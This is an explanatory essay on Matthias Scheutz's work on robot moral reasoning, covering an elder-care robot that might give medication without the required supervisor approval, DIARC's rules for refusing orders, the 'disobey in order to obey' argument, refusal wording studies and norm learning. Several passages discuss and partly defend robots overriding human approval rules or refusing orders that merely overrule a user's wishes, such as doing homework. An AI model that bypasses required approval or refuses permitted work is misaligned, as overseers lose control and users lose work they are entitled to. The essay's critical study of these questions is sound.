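# Matthias Scheutz on moral competence and norm-following in autonomous robots

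## The elder-care robot: why Scheutz wants moral reasoning built in

Matthias Scheutz is a professor of cognitive and computer science at Tufts University in Massachusetts, where he directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory. He came to robotics from philosophy, and the lab's *Our Team* page lists a doctorate in philosophy from Vienna and a joint one in cognitive science and computer science from Indiana University. By 2009 he was publishing experiments on robots that disobey people, and much of his work since has dealt with how a robot should behave when its decisions can hurt someone. He also heads a company, Thinking Robots, according to his Robotics Summit profile.

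In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research gave a team under Scheutz a grant to study moral competence in robots, meaning the ability to recognise morally charged situations, reason about them with norms, act accordingly and justify the action. A norm is a community's shared expectation about what one should or should not do in a given context. Scheutz's main partners were Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The project was to end with demanding demonstrations of robots acting ethically amid conflicting goals, according to its page, *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*. In an interview with Kevin Stacey (2014) for Brown, Malle described a situation such a robot might face, in which a cancer patient begs for more morphine and nobody can reach the doctor who has to approve it.

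A very similar case is central to *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, a chapter that Scheutz circulated in 2014 and published in 2016. He wrote it for people who design a robot's architecture, the overall organisation of the software through which it perceives, reasons, talks and acts. He borrows a classification from the philosopher James Moor. An ethical impact agent is any machine that can do someone good or harm, such as a coffeemaker, which may make the coffee too hot. An implicit ethical agent does no moral reasoning itself, but its designers built in precautions. Most robots that steer around obstacles are of this kind.

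An explicit ethical agent represents ethical information and reasons with it. In *Making Moral Machines* (2021), Formosa and Ryan explain this with Moor's comparison to a chess program, which represents the board and the legal moves and then calculates a good one. Scheutz wants robots that work among people to become explicit ethical agents. He doesn't ask for full ethical agents, Moor's last category, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

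### A decision rule and its repairs

Scheutz argues that designers can't guard against every accident, because robots in the open world keep meeting situations no one anticipated. In one of his examples, a cat jumps onto a stopped vacuum robot, takes fright when the robot starts moving again, leaps off and sprains its ankle. In another, a precaution causes the accident when a delivery robot's obstacle avoidance makes it stop dead as a warehouse worker dashes past, and the worker runs into it. Neither robot detects that it has hurt anyone, so neither can learn from the accident. Giving robots the ability to learn doesn't restore the designers' control either, because a robot that picks up new behaviour after leaving the factory is harder to predict.

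Scheutz considers whether engineers could patch the decision-making software. He takes the simplest possible rule, "in situation S, do action A", supposes that A is morally wrong in S, and tries one repair after another.

The obvious repair is a list of impermissible actions. The robot does A only if A is not on the list. But now it may just stand there, and sometimes standing there is also wrong. So the designer puts "no action" on the list too, and tells the robot to pick the best of whatever remains:

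permitted actions in S = all actions that are applicable in S and not on the list

This works unless every applicable action, including inaction, is on the list. In that case the rule returns no answer and the robot does nothing, even though inaction is forbidden.

At that point the designer might let the robot fall back on utility, a number that ranks actions by how well they serve the robot's goals. The trouble is that an ordinary utility function contains nothing about how grave a wrong is, so the action with the top score could be the worst one morally. Scheutz adds, with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that some rights hold whatever the sums come to, and that killing a person is never acceptable. (This is not much help with his own later example of a self-driving car, which must either hit a boy in the road or swerve into a parked car with someone inside. Either choice will probably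 kill.)

The most ambitious repair is a "moral utility function", which weighs moral costs and benefits together with ordinary ones. Scheutz imagines a robot that finds a severely wounded person. It carries the person straight to hospital under one set of running costs, but calls for help and waits under another, in which carrying takes too much energy. Only the energy costs differ between the two versions; the moral costs are identical. Most people would say that energy costs should never decide this. To get that result, the function would have to give ordinary costs less weight as the moral stakes rise, but the moral values were already supposed to account for those stakes.

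A defender of utility could reply that the robot should compare moral costs first and consider energy only to break ties, though Scheutz does not discuss this option. The robot would then help the wounded person, but it would also drain its battery to avoid the slightest discourtesy. So his broader point still holds that the right way to combine moral and ordinary costs seems to vary with the situation, and nobody has a formula for it.

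In practice, the robot may also not know how much harm each person stands to suffer, and finding out can be dangerous. Scheutz gives the example of a military transport vehicle that detours into enemy territory with wounded people on board, just to see whether a rescue is feasible. The calculation may take longer than the emergency allows, and designers can work out the answers in advance only for situations they can list.

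### The patient in pain

Even if all of that were solved, Scheutz thinks the robot would still be unable to handle some situations, because people disagree about what to do in them. He calls these moral dilemmas, using the term loosely for situations where moral requirements conflict and every option may cause harm.

A robot cares for a largely immobile person at home. It prepares food, feeds the patient, makes sure the patient takes the right medicine, and alerts a remote supervisor if the patient's health gets worse. It aims to keep the patient's pain as low as possible, and it is obliged to consult the supervisor before giving any medication. One morning, after a very bad night, the patient is in excruciating pain. The robot notices the patient's expression and offers to help find a more comfortable position, but the patient asks for pain medication instead. The robot knows that the medication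 is appropriate here and would have no medical side effects. It tries repeatedly to reach the supervisor, but the wireless connection is down. The robot must either give the drug without consulting the supervisor or let the patient suffer needlessly.

Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), write the case out in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. With O for "it is obligatory that", the robot has two norms:

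- If the robot has no permission, then O(not giving the drug).
- If the patient is in pain, then O(giving the drug).

Both conditions hold, so the robot has both obligations, but it cannot physically meet both. This conflict becomes a logical contradiction if we add the principle, usually credited to Kant, that "ought" implies "can". The two obligations combine into an obligation to do both things, and the principle then implies that the robot can do both, which it can't.

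Scheutz and Malle suggest that the same principle might let the robot resolve the conflict. The robot ought to obtain permission, but it can't while the connection is down, so that obligation lapses. They write that the ban on giving the drug without permission then lapses too. The robot stores this reasoning and later uses it to justify itself to the supervisor.

The last step looks wrong. The robot cannot get permission, but it can withhold the drug, so "ought implies can" does not lift the ban. The robot needs some other basis for concluding that the ban serves no purpose this morning. A rule that requires human approval would be of little use if it lapsed whenever the human was out of reach. The example also assumes the robot already knows that the drug is harmless for this patient now, which is what a supervisor is there to check.

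Scheutz expects that a human carer's decision would depend on how severe the pain is, how much empathy the carer has, how willing the carer is to ignore strict orders, and whether the carer could justify ignoring them afterwards. He concludes that people in such cases reason with explicit ideas of obligation, duty, norm and value, helped by moral emotions, and that a robot needs at least some of the same capacities.

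Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, divide moral competence into five elements: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect (detecting violations, judging who is to blame), moral decision making and action, and moral communication. A robot could have some of these without the others. Malle and Scheutz don't think it has to feel anything. If it minimised people's pain by attending carefully to their condition, few would insist that it was acting immorally, though it might have to express concern before people accepted it.

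Malle and Scheutz describe human norms as heavily dependent on context and changing as people observe what others expect and punish. In their account, norms form a loose hierarchy from concrete rules up to abstract values, and the order shifts a little with each context. The elder-care robot needs to make this kind of shift by ranking "relieve pain" above "consult the supervisor" for one morning. But Malle and Scheutz concede that the research offers little guidance on how the human mind represents its network of norms.

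The case for explicit moral reasoning is weakest here. Most of the 2016 chapter shows that simple rules and utility calculations fail, but that doesn't mean reasoning with norms succeeds, since a robot that reasons with norms is just as short of time and information. Scheutz and Malle admit that even with explicit obligations and permissions, the reasoning may not yield any action the robot can perform. Their first modification to DIARC, the robot architecture of Scheutz's group, again begins with a list of impermissible actions, and adds a moral reasoner, if the robot has one, that can recommend an override.

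Scheutz says it is still unclear what human moral competence consists of, but argues that engineers can't wait for psychologists and philosophers to agree while more and more capable robots go into use. He closes with nine research questions. Some concern how a robot can detect a morally charged context or tell that all its options are impermissible. Others concern how to pick the best of several impermissible actions and how to represent norms. He also asks whether people will accept moral robots. Three of the nine (how to bring moral values into utility calculations, how to handle the knowledge and computation required, and how to decide within a time limit) are the same problems that made the moral utility function unworkable. Three years into the Navy project, Scheutz wrote in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (2017) that no cognitive architecture had even rudimentary moral competence,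 which presumably included his own.

Explicit norms do have an advantage over a bare utility score because they let the robot say which rule it broke and for what purpose. Scheutz reports that in the earlier experiments on disobedient robots, participants accepted a robot's violation of commands to serve the team's goal as long as the robot justified it.

### Safe robots or moral robots

Scheutz writes that morally competent robots are the only way to minimise harm, short of prohibiting autonomous robots, and he dismisses prohibition in a parenthesis as unrealistic. But there are many options between those two, such as letting robots into hospitals and homes while restricting what they decide there.

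Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue for roughly that. They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that does moral reasoning without real-time input from a person. They single out Scheutz as a proponent and quote his sentence about the only way to minimise harm, but omit its clause on prohibition, which makes him sound more absolute than he does in the text on his laboratory's site. Their objection doesn't depend on the omission. They argue that lawn mowers and lift doors can hurt people too, and that the remedy has always been a guard, a sensor or a limit on where people use the machine, such as keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres.

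They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation all day, and no one expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack, is used where lives are at stake, but the human operator makes the decision. If the potential for harm were enough to require moral reasoning, they say, phones, fridges and kettles would need it too. They propose a moratorium on the commercial sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

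The kettle is a poor counterexample because Scheutz is talking about machines that make their own decisions, and a kettle makes none. The guards and sensors are a better one, and they apply to his own cases. A weight sensor would have saved the cat, but moral reasoning without one would not have, because the robot wouldn't have known the cat was there. Scheutz expressly leaves perception out of his discussion. The elder-care dilemma also has ordinary solutions: a second communication line, a deputy supervisor, or a standing instruction from the doctor that allows this drug up to a stated dose. Scheutz could rightly reply that the instruction won't cover every case. How much that matters depends on how often uncovered cases arise and how bad the robot's default behaviour is when they do, and he gives no figures on either.

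Formosa and Ryan defend artificial moral agents against this critique, but they concede that not every potentially harmful machine should be one, since a toaster, for example, only has to be safe. They think a robot needs moral reasoning when inaction would allow harm, when it must weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with some other value, provided that handing the decision to a human is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. A robot designed only for safety might pressure a patient to take medicine the patient has decided to refuse. Formosa and Ryan also discuss Robbins's later proposal to restrict the context by "enveloping" AI systems, as a dishwasher encloses the washing of dishes in a box. For self-driving cars this would mean special zones without pedestrians or human drivers. They answer that people everywhere else would still face human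 drivers, who are more dangerous, and that a car could still break down in front of another inside the zone.

Under their conditions, there is a reasonable case for giving Scheutz's robot some moral discretion, because a safety rule conflicts with relieving pain and no human is available. The case is weaker than the one for the car, because the car has only a fraction of a second to act, whereas the robot could have consulted a human if the wireless had not failed.

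Formosa and Ryan also set the bar for an explicit ethical agent quite low. A car would qualify if it counted the pedestrians in each lane and swerved towards the smaller number, on the principle that it should maximise happiness. They think engineers could probably build a crude version now. But Scheutz says this kind of calculation is bound to fail in a dilemma, so one can accept their whole case and still have no reason to prefer his norm-based reasoning.

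Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an "artificial moral agent". Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), machine ethicists who replied jointly to the critique, include implicitly ethical machines. Their definition would therefore cover the "safe robots" that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend, even though those two want to abolish the term.

### How human-like should the robot be?

Scheutz calls for robots that resolve morally charged situations in human-like ways. This assumes that people want the same things from a robot as from a person, and his own work with Malle found evidence against that. In 2015 they and their colleagues reported two online experiments with a total of 316 participants. Each participant judged either a human or a robot that had to choose between doing nothing, which would let several people die, and sacrificing one person to save them. Participants expected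 the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the human, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not making it.

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016), in *Which robot am I thinking about*, found the asymmetry again in three further studies, where four people would die if the agent did nothing and one would die if it acted. People blamed robots more for inaction than for action, and did the reverse for humans. They seemed to be picturing a mechanical robot, so the result may not carry over to a machine with a face. If it does, a robot that copied a hesitant human would be blamed more than the human. These were judgements about killing, and people may judge a breach of medical procedure quite differently, so the studies don't show whether people would rather the elder-care robot gave the drug.

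Scheutz and Malle want findings of this kind to inform the functional, moral and legal requirements for robots that can take or save lives. The findings are a sensible guide to what the public will tolerate, but they don't settle what the robot ought to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make this distinction in another context, noting that people's acceptance of location tracking on their phones doesn't make the practice acceptable.

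In 2016, Scheutz and Thomas Arnold, a frequent co-author, argued against using a "moral Turing test" to judge a robot's moral competence. In this test, judges compare a machine's moral answers with a person's, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which. Scheutz and Arnold objected that the test rewards deception, that a good answer can hide bad reasoning, and that imitating humans may hold a machine to a lower standard than it could reach. They proposed verification instead, meaning that designers should build transparent reasoning processes that reliably indicate in advance how the system will perform.

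The test still has supporters, and *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends it as good enough to establish that an AI acts morally. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a representative sample of 299 US adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, above those written by humans on almost every dimension, without knowing which were which. That result somewhat supports Arnold and Scheutz, because participants rated only written judgements, and a hospital couldn't use those ratings to predict what a robot would do with the key to the medicine cabinet.

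In the case of the patient in pain, engineers could verify that the robot always tries to reach the supervisor first, never exceeds a given dose, and records its reasons. But to verify that it makes the right choice when the connection fails, they would first have to agree on what the right choice is. Scheutz picked the case because people disagree about that.

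## The robot at the table edge: how DIARC refuses an order

The elder-care robot is hypothetical, but *Sorry, I Can’t Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes a real robot that refuses an order and gives a reason. The robot, a 23-inch-tall humanoid called a Nao, stands on a table and is ordered to walk forward over the edge. Gordon Briggs was then working in Scheutz's laboratory. The robot ran on DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect, Reflection and Cognition).

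### How DIARC works

In *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*, Scheutz, Williams and colleagues call DIARC an architecture scheme, a template that engineers fill with the components a particular robot needs. A typical DIARC robot has a speech recogniser that turns sound into text and a parser that turns the text into logical expressions. A dialogue component works out how to respond. A belief component stores facts and draws inferences from them, a goal manager chooses actions and supervises them, and a vision component looks for objects. The components run at the same time, each at its own speed, and send one another messages as logical expressions.

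Soar and ACT-R, both much older than DIARC, developed around a central system of if-then rules. Architectures of this family usually run in a fixed cycle of perceiving, thinking and acting, with a step every 50 or 100 milliseconds. Their modules communicate through a shared working memory, which can become a bottleneck. DIARC has no common cycle and doesn't require a central memory. Researchers use Soar and ACT-R largely to model human thinking, whereas Scheutz's group designed DIARC to run robots in real time and only later used it for some models of cognition.

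DIARC robots can also learn from a single spoken instruction. In one demonstration a person tells a robot to pick up a knife by the handle, but the robot doesn't know the word "handle". The speech recogniser gives the unknown word a label, and the parser infers from the sentence that it names some part of the knife. The robot says "OK" and tries, the vision component can't find any such part, and the robot asks what a handle is. The person answers that it is the orange part of the knife. The belief component stores this and notifies the vision component, so the robot succeeds when it hears the order again. (What it has learned is "the orange part of the knife", so a knife with a black handle would presumably require another lesson.)

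*Sous Chef?* (Scheutz, Wyss and Peterson, 2025) describes a team of robots that learns a whole task, assembling fast food, through spoken dialogue and can then do the work immediately.

According to the overview's general description of DIARC, before a robot acts, the goal manager checks that the action isn't forbidden and wouldn't lead to a forbidden state. Then it checks the action's practical preconditions. The 2015 paper deals with an earlier step, when the robot decides whether to accept the order.

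### Five conditions and a rule

A directive is an utterance that asks or orders someone to do something. Linguists call the circumstances that make it appropriate "felicity conditions", and Briggs and Scheutz list five that should hold before a robot accepts a directive to do X:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do X.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do X, both normally and at the moment.
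3. Goal priority and timing: it is able to do X right now, given whatever else it has to do.
4. Social role and obligation: its role obliges it to do X.
5. Normative permissibility: doing X violates no norm.

Robots could already refuse for lack of knowledge or ability, and machine ethicists were working on the fifth condition. Briggs and Scheutz wanted one architecture that could handle all five and give the matching excuse. Their paper concentrates on obligation and permissibility, which they combine in a single rule:

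obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is the result someone wants. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obligated to bring φ about and is not permitted to leave it undone.

In standard deontic logic the second half of the rule would be redundant, because "obligatory" just means "not permitted to omit". The rule makes sense only because the obligation comes from the speaker's role and the permission comes from a norm about harm, so the norm can defeat the obligation.

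Briggs and Scheutz define two roles, supervisor and administrator. The robot is obligated to do what a supervisor wants, unless the goal is reserved for administrators. For those goals, an administrator's wish creates the obligation. An order from anyone else creates no obligation, and the robot declines it.

The norm about harm is equally short:

unsafe(φ) ⇒ per(α, ¬φ), for every agent α

A goal counts as unsafe if it could harm any agent, including the robot itself. The norm only permits the robot to decline an unsafe goal, but this permission works as a veto because the main rule prevents the robot from adopting any goal it is permitted to decline.

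In practice, the robot applies "could possibly harm" only to hazards for which someone has written a rule. Taken literally, the phrase would rule out most useful work in a kitchen. Under the table rule, moving forward one metre could harm the robot if there is no support ahead and no exception applies. A robot with no rule about hot stoves would treat a hot stove as safe. So designers still have to think of each danger in advance, which Scheutz himself says they can't do.

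*Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) gives three examples of social mistakes that a robot should avoid, and the 2015 rules would prevent only some of them. In the first, a stranger in the street tells a robot to follow, and it does. The supervisor rule prevents this because the stranger has no authority. In the second, a care home resident asks for help in another room, and the robot leaves the common area where it is supposed to stay. The resident has some claim on the robot, but the rules can't limit that claim to requests that fit the robot's current duties. In the third, a contractor asks for one more plank for the floor, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The rules don't prevent this because the contractor is a legitimate supervisor and nobody gets hurt.

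The rules wouldn't help the patient in pain much either. If giving medication were a reserved goal, the patient's request would create no obligation, and the robot would refuse however bad the pain was. The rules cover harm from obeying an order but not harm from doing nothing.

### What happened on the table

In the demonstration, a person first gives the robot two harmless orders, to sit down and then to stand up. The robot says "Okay" and complies each time.

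Then the person says, "Walk forward." The dialogue component recognises a directive and confirms with the goal manager that the robot knows how to walk. The speaker has the authority to give the order, and the robot has no belief that walking is dangerous, so it adopts the goal. The script for walking starts by switching on the sonar sensors, which find no surface ahead. The goal manager marks the goal as failed and records in the belief component that there is no support ahead and that this is why the goal failed. The dialogue component looks up the reason and the robot replies, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

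A sensor check in the walking script stopped the robot, just as a sensor stops a robot vacuum at the top of the stairs. No norm has been involved so far. In Moor's terms, the robot has acted as an implicit ethical agent.

When the person repeats the order, the robot reasons explicitly with a norm, though only a little. It already believes that there is no support ahead, so it infers that walking forward could harm it, that the goal is therefore unsafe, and that it may decline. It never adopts the goal, and the sonar plays no further role. The dialogue component searches for a reason, finds that the goal is provably unsafe, and produces "But, it is unsafe."

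The person says, "I will catch you," and the robot answers, "Okay." The rule about missing support applies only when there is no exception, and the promise counts as one. The robot can no longer infer that harm will result, so it is no longer permitted to decline, and the supervisor's order is binding again. When the person repeats "Walk forward," the robot says "Okay" and steps off the table into the person's arms.

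Briggs and Scheutz don't explain the most interesting step, which is how the software turns "I will catch you" into an exception. They also don't say why the sonar check, which would still have found no support, didn't stop the robot again.

The conversation shows that explicit rules let the robot explain what is wrong with an order and let the person tell it about a circumstance it has missed. A cliff sensor alone allows neither, though van Wynsberghe and Robbins, whose case for safe robots over moral ones came up earlier, could fairly say that a sensor is enough to keep a robot on a table.

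However, the robot cannot check the promise to catch it. It doesn't look for outstretched arms or consider whether the person has dropped it before. Briggs and Scheutz later admitted in a magazine article that someone could have tricked their "credulous robot" into walking off the table and damaging itself.

The system in the 2015 paper has one safety principle. Its function for picking an explanation is handcrafted, case by case, and Briggs and Scheutz say they would prefer something more general. Two similar videos show the robot refusing to walk into an obstacle and refusing an order from a speaker who lacks the required authority. Briggs and Scheutz planned to run the system through many simulated orders, have online raters judge the replies, and test it with people in the laboratory, but the paper reports no results from these evaluations. The laboratory's experiments with a robot that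 protests against knocking down a tower of cans don't test this system, because a hidden person controlled that robot.

### Language models as components

The refusal rules depend on other parts of DIARC. If the parser mistakes one action for another, the robot checks the safety of the wrong action. If the sensors miss the table's edge, the robot finds no reason to refuse. In 2025 the group published work on using neural networks for both language and perception.

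Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues, in *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures*, compared two ways of adding a large language model to DIARC. In one, the model rewrites messy speech as simple English for DIARC's existing grammar-based parser. In the other, the model replaces the parser and produces the logical expression itself. The second method did much better. On about 2,000 test sentences involving familiar actions, the best model used as a parser named the right action 98% of the time, against 73% for the best model used for rewriting. The researchers had expected rewriting to do at least as well, and would have preferred it because people can inspect a grammar.

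Both methods failed on actions that were absent from the training data. The best parser got 23% of the names right and the rewriting method got none, even when the prompt listed the new actions. This is a serious problem for an architecture promoted as letting people teach it new actions by talking to it. The models were small versions of Llama 2, from 2023. Sarathy and colleagues say they have no reason to believe that model size would change the results, which is hard to accept given how much language models have improved since then. Their advice to check a model's output against logical constraints before the robot acts on it applies to better models too, because even a parser that is nearly always right will sometimes send the wrong action to the safety rules.

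In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) connected DIARC to OpenVLA, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements of a robot arm. They trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activations to recover statements such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the gripper holds the bowl". DIARC stores these as beliefs and could, for example, detect that a bowl can't be on the plate and in the drawer at once. The classifiers were more than 90% accurate at most layers of the network. But the tests covered only ten simulated tasks with the same few objects, and the training data came only from runs in which the arm succeeded, so the classifiers never learned from failures, when a safety monitor matters most. The system also only monitors the robot, and Lu and colleagues leave having DIARC intervene when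 it finds a contradiction to future work.

### "Disobey in order to obey"

Scheutz made the argument for a general audience in an essay for The Conversation, which TIME republished as *Why Robots Need to be Able to Say 'No'* (2016). He writes that "robots must be able to disobey in order to obey" and lists orders that a robot shouldn't carry out. A forgetful owner tells an elder-care robot to wash clothes that have just been washed. A preschooler orders a daycare robot to throw a ball out of the window, and a student wants a robot tutor to do all the homework. Someone tells a robot to run the garbage disposal with spoons and knives in it. In the more dangerous cases, someone tells a car to back up while the dog is asleep behind it, or tells a kitchen robot standing behind the chef to lift a knife and walk forward.

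The slogan fits the laundry, garbage disposal and dog examples well, because the owner has overlooked something and the robot does what the owner really wants by refusing the literal order. It doesn't fit the homework example, where the student knows exactly what the order means and a robot that refuses puts the interests of the school, or the student's own long-term interests, above the student's wishes. The essay treats both kinds of refusal alike, but people will readily accept a robot that corrects their oversights and are likely to object more to one that overrules them.

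Scheutz says that his programs are a long way from handling these examples, because whether throwing a ball does harm depends on where it lands. A child might pretend to play catch and then duck so that the ball flies out of the window. Someone who tells the robot "I will catch you" could be tricking it in the same way.

Briggs and Scheutz call their robot credulous in *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, a Scientific American article that appeared online in October 2016 and in print as "The Case for Robot Disobedience". They open with HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but argue that superintelligent machines are the least of our worries for now and that the main problem is the people who give the orders. In one of their examples, a distracted owner tells a robot to pour the olive oil, not realising that it is still next to the hot stove, and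 it starts a fire. In another, a prankster sends a care robot off to buy a pizza while the elderly woman it looks after is asleep on a park bench. In a third, a man who is late for work orders his autonomous car to speed up on black ice.

Their reply was reasonable for the robots they had in mind. The Nao had no plans of its own, and a person with bad intentions could do more damage with it than it could do by itself. But they compare the two dangers using only invented cases, and give no figures on how often people give robots harmful orders or how often a robot would wrongly refuse a good one.

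The bigger difficulty is that a robot that discounts some of what people tell it, in order to resist liars, will sometimes keep refusing when the person is right. Suppose the Nao's sonar is faulty and reports an edge in the middle of the floor. Under the 2015 rules, someone can correct the robot with one sentence, but a malicious person can persuade it to walk off a table just as easily. Making the robot harder to persuade would hinder both, and Briggs and Scheutz don't discuss how hard it should be. The rules also make no exception for an order to stop, so a robot that believed stopping could hurt someone would be allowed to carry on.

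In the Scientific American podcast *Getting Robots to Say No* (2016), Briggs explained that the phrase "for the time being" was meant to avoid ruling out the more distant danger. He thought attention was limited and nearer problems deserved it. That was a judgement about priorities at the time, and it concerned robots whose grounds for refusal someone had written down. We can infer little from it about machines that learn their behaviour in training, where nobody has written a rule that an engineer could read and correct.

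### How harshly to refuse

The Nao's refusals are short and neutral, and Briggs and Scheutz wrote them without testing how people would react. The 2021 paper examines the wording of refusals using the idea of "face" from politeness theory, meaning the public self-image that people want to protect. Refusing an order on moral grounds threatens the face of the person who gave it, because it implies that they wanted something wrong. Briggs and colleagues expected the harshness of the best refusal to match how bad the request was.

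In one experiment, 58 Americans recruited online watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two people the board game Battleship. One player leaves the room to take a phone call. The other then asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot refuses mildly, with a question such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or harshly, by telling the person that the request is wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and refusal, in varying order, and rated the robot after each.

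The robot's average likeability fell below its starting level in all four cases, but the drop was clear only when it harshly rebuked the person who wanted a hint. There was very strong evidence that participants also found that rebuke too harsh. There was weaker evidence that they found the mild question not harsh enough in the wallet case, and it didn't significantly lower the robot's likeability. So the hypothesis held for harshness but only half held for likeability. Briggs and colleagues suggest that a robot unsure how bad a request is should choose the milder wording.

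A mild refusal also has risks. Earlier studies by Williams and Jackson, two of the paper's authors, found that a robot that merely asks for clarification of an improper request can be a bad influence on the person asking and on bystanders. In the Battleship videos, the wording of the refusal didn't affect how wrong people thought the request was. Briggs and colleagues suspect this is because the robot didn't hint in either reply that it might eventually comply. If they are right, a robot can be polite as long as it clearly refuses. But the participants only watched the videos, so their ratings don't show whether the player would have left the wallet alone.

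Briggs and colleagues also treat the result as a reason not to let neural networks alone write a robot's refusals. They argue that such systems produce text without regard to whether it is accurate or moral. The experiment, which compared two wordings the researchers had chosen, is evidence that tone matters. But no language model took part, so it isn't evidence that one would get the tone wrong.

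## The mug in the kitchen: where a robot's norms could come from

Briggs and Scheutz hand-coded the rule about harm that let the Nao refuse to walk off a table. A robot in a shared kitchen would need far more norms, and most of them are too obvious for anyone to have written down. For example, people don't drink from a stranger's used mug or wash a plate while someone is still eating from it.

Scheutz talked about unwritten norms in *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, an April 2024 article in Tufts Now, his university's news site. He objected to "value alignment", the usual name for the problem of making machines behave consistently with human values. He would call it "norm alignment", because machines don't have values. Holding an open umbrella over his head during a meeting, he said, would violate nobody's values but would clearly break a social norm.

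The remark about machines doesn't count against value alignment, because the values in that phrase are human ones. The umbrella example is a better argument, since much of what makes a robot tolerable in an office has little to do with anyone's values. But a robot that followed all its community's norms would follow the unjust ones too, and people need something like values to criticise a norm. Scheutz's proposal partly allows for this. Engineers would start with the law and broad principles ("don't kill, don't steal, be polite"), and the robot would then adapt these to the culture and learn local norms. He doesn't say what the robot should do when a local norm conflicts with a principle. He holds a patent on a system for testing whether robots behave ethically.

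### What the robot has to store

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do, or not do, some action in some context, if enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it. Queueing for coffee is a norm by this definition, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands that others do it.

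A robot would therefore store an action, a context and two numbers. One number is the strength of the demand, from 0 (forbidden) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required). The other reflects how many people comply. The two usually rise together, but when a norm is changing, the demand can stay strong while fewer people comply.

Norms depend heavily on context. When the researchers asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the answers applied to only one scene. Malle and colleagues suggest two ways a robot could activate the right norms. It could gather clues until it is confident that it is in a library, and then load the library norms. Or each thing it notices could activate the norms for that thing, so that seeing someone else's phone activates the norm against touching it, and the robot never has to decide what kind of place it is in.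 In the kitchen, the robot also has to notice what people are doing, because it should do opposite things with the same mug when people are serving drinks and when they are washing up.

A robot could learn new norms from instructions, from how people behave, from the consequences of their behaviour, and from approval or disapproval. All of these sources have gaps, and people rarely state norms aloud. On a hot beach many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queueing is a norm, and a robot couldn't tell the difference from behaviour alone. The fact that people wait is a clue, since everyone would rather be served at once. Prohibitions are harder to observe because someone who obeys one usually does nothing visible. A robot can learn a prohibition from scolding, but only after someone has broken it, and scolding is rarest in the well-behaved communities where one would most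 like to train a robot.

Malle and colleagues recommend a hybrid in which designers install a starting set of norms for the robot's role and the robot updates it by watching, asking and taking instruction. They don't want robots to learn by trial and error around people. They admit that some teachers will try to corrupt the robot, but trust the rest of the community to correct it. Scheutz proposed essentially the same hybrid in 2024. His laboratory also uses a stricter safeguard. According to Tufts Now, its robots accept new facts only from people they have been set up to trust.

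### Deciding which norm to break

Norms conflict constantly, and Malle and colleagues want the strength of demand to determine which one gives way. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) worked out a way to do this for a simulated vacuum robot. They write each norm in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. One norm is "always: no human is injured." They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another.

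When the robot can't obey every norm, it may suspend one for a time step at a cost equal to the norm's weight. It picks the plan with the lowest expected total cost, and each step into the future counts 1% less than the one before. The weights are:

- Keep all rooms clean: 1
- Don't talk to people while they are speaking: 5
- Don't get damaged: 200
- Don't injure people or allow them to be injured: 40,000

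Suppose there is broken glass on the floor, and at each step a person in the next room has a one-in-eight chance of walking in. The robot can't warn anyone. The penalty for leaving the glass for a single step is 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, which carries a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums.

Now suppose the person is on the phone and the robot can warn them. Reaching them takes one step, and there is an 80% chance the call is still going on, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After that the robot can leave the glass there forever, for a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

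These decisions are sensible, but they depend heavily on the weights and the discount rate. If cleanliness had a weight of 3, warning the person and leaving the glass would carry a penalty of about 304, and the robot would damage itself instead. It would also damage itself if the weights stayed the same but each step counted only 0.1% less than the one before, because a permanently dirty floor would then carry a penalty of 1,000. Kasenberg and Scheutz discount the future to keep the sums finite, and they concede that whether later wrongs should count for less is debatable.

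The method also looks a lot like the "moral utility function" that Scheutz rejected in his chapter on moral competency. At these weights, leaving a floor dirty forever is as bad as a 1-in-400 chance of injuring someone, so the robot would accept a slightly smaller risk of injury to get the floor clean. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention a strict ranking of norms as an option for later work. Each weight is at least attached to a norm that people can read, though the robot's ability to explain itself is also left to future work.

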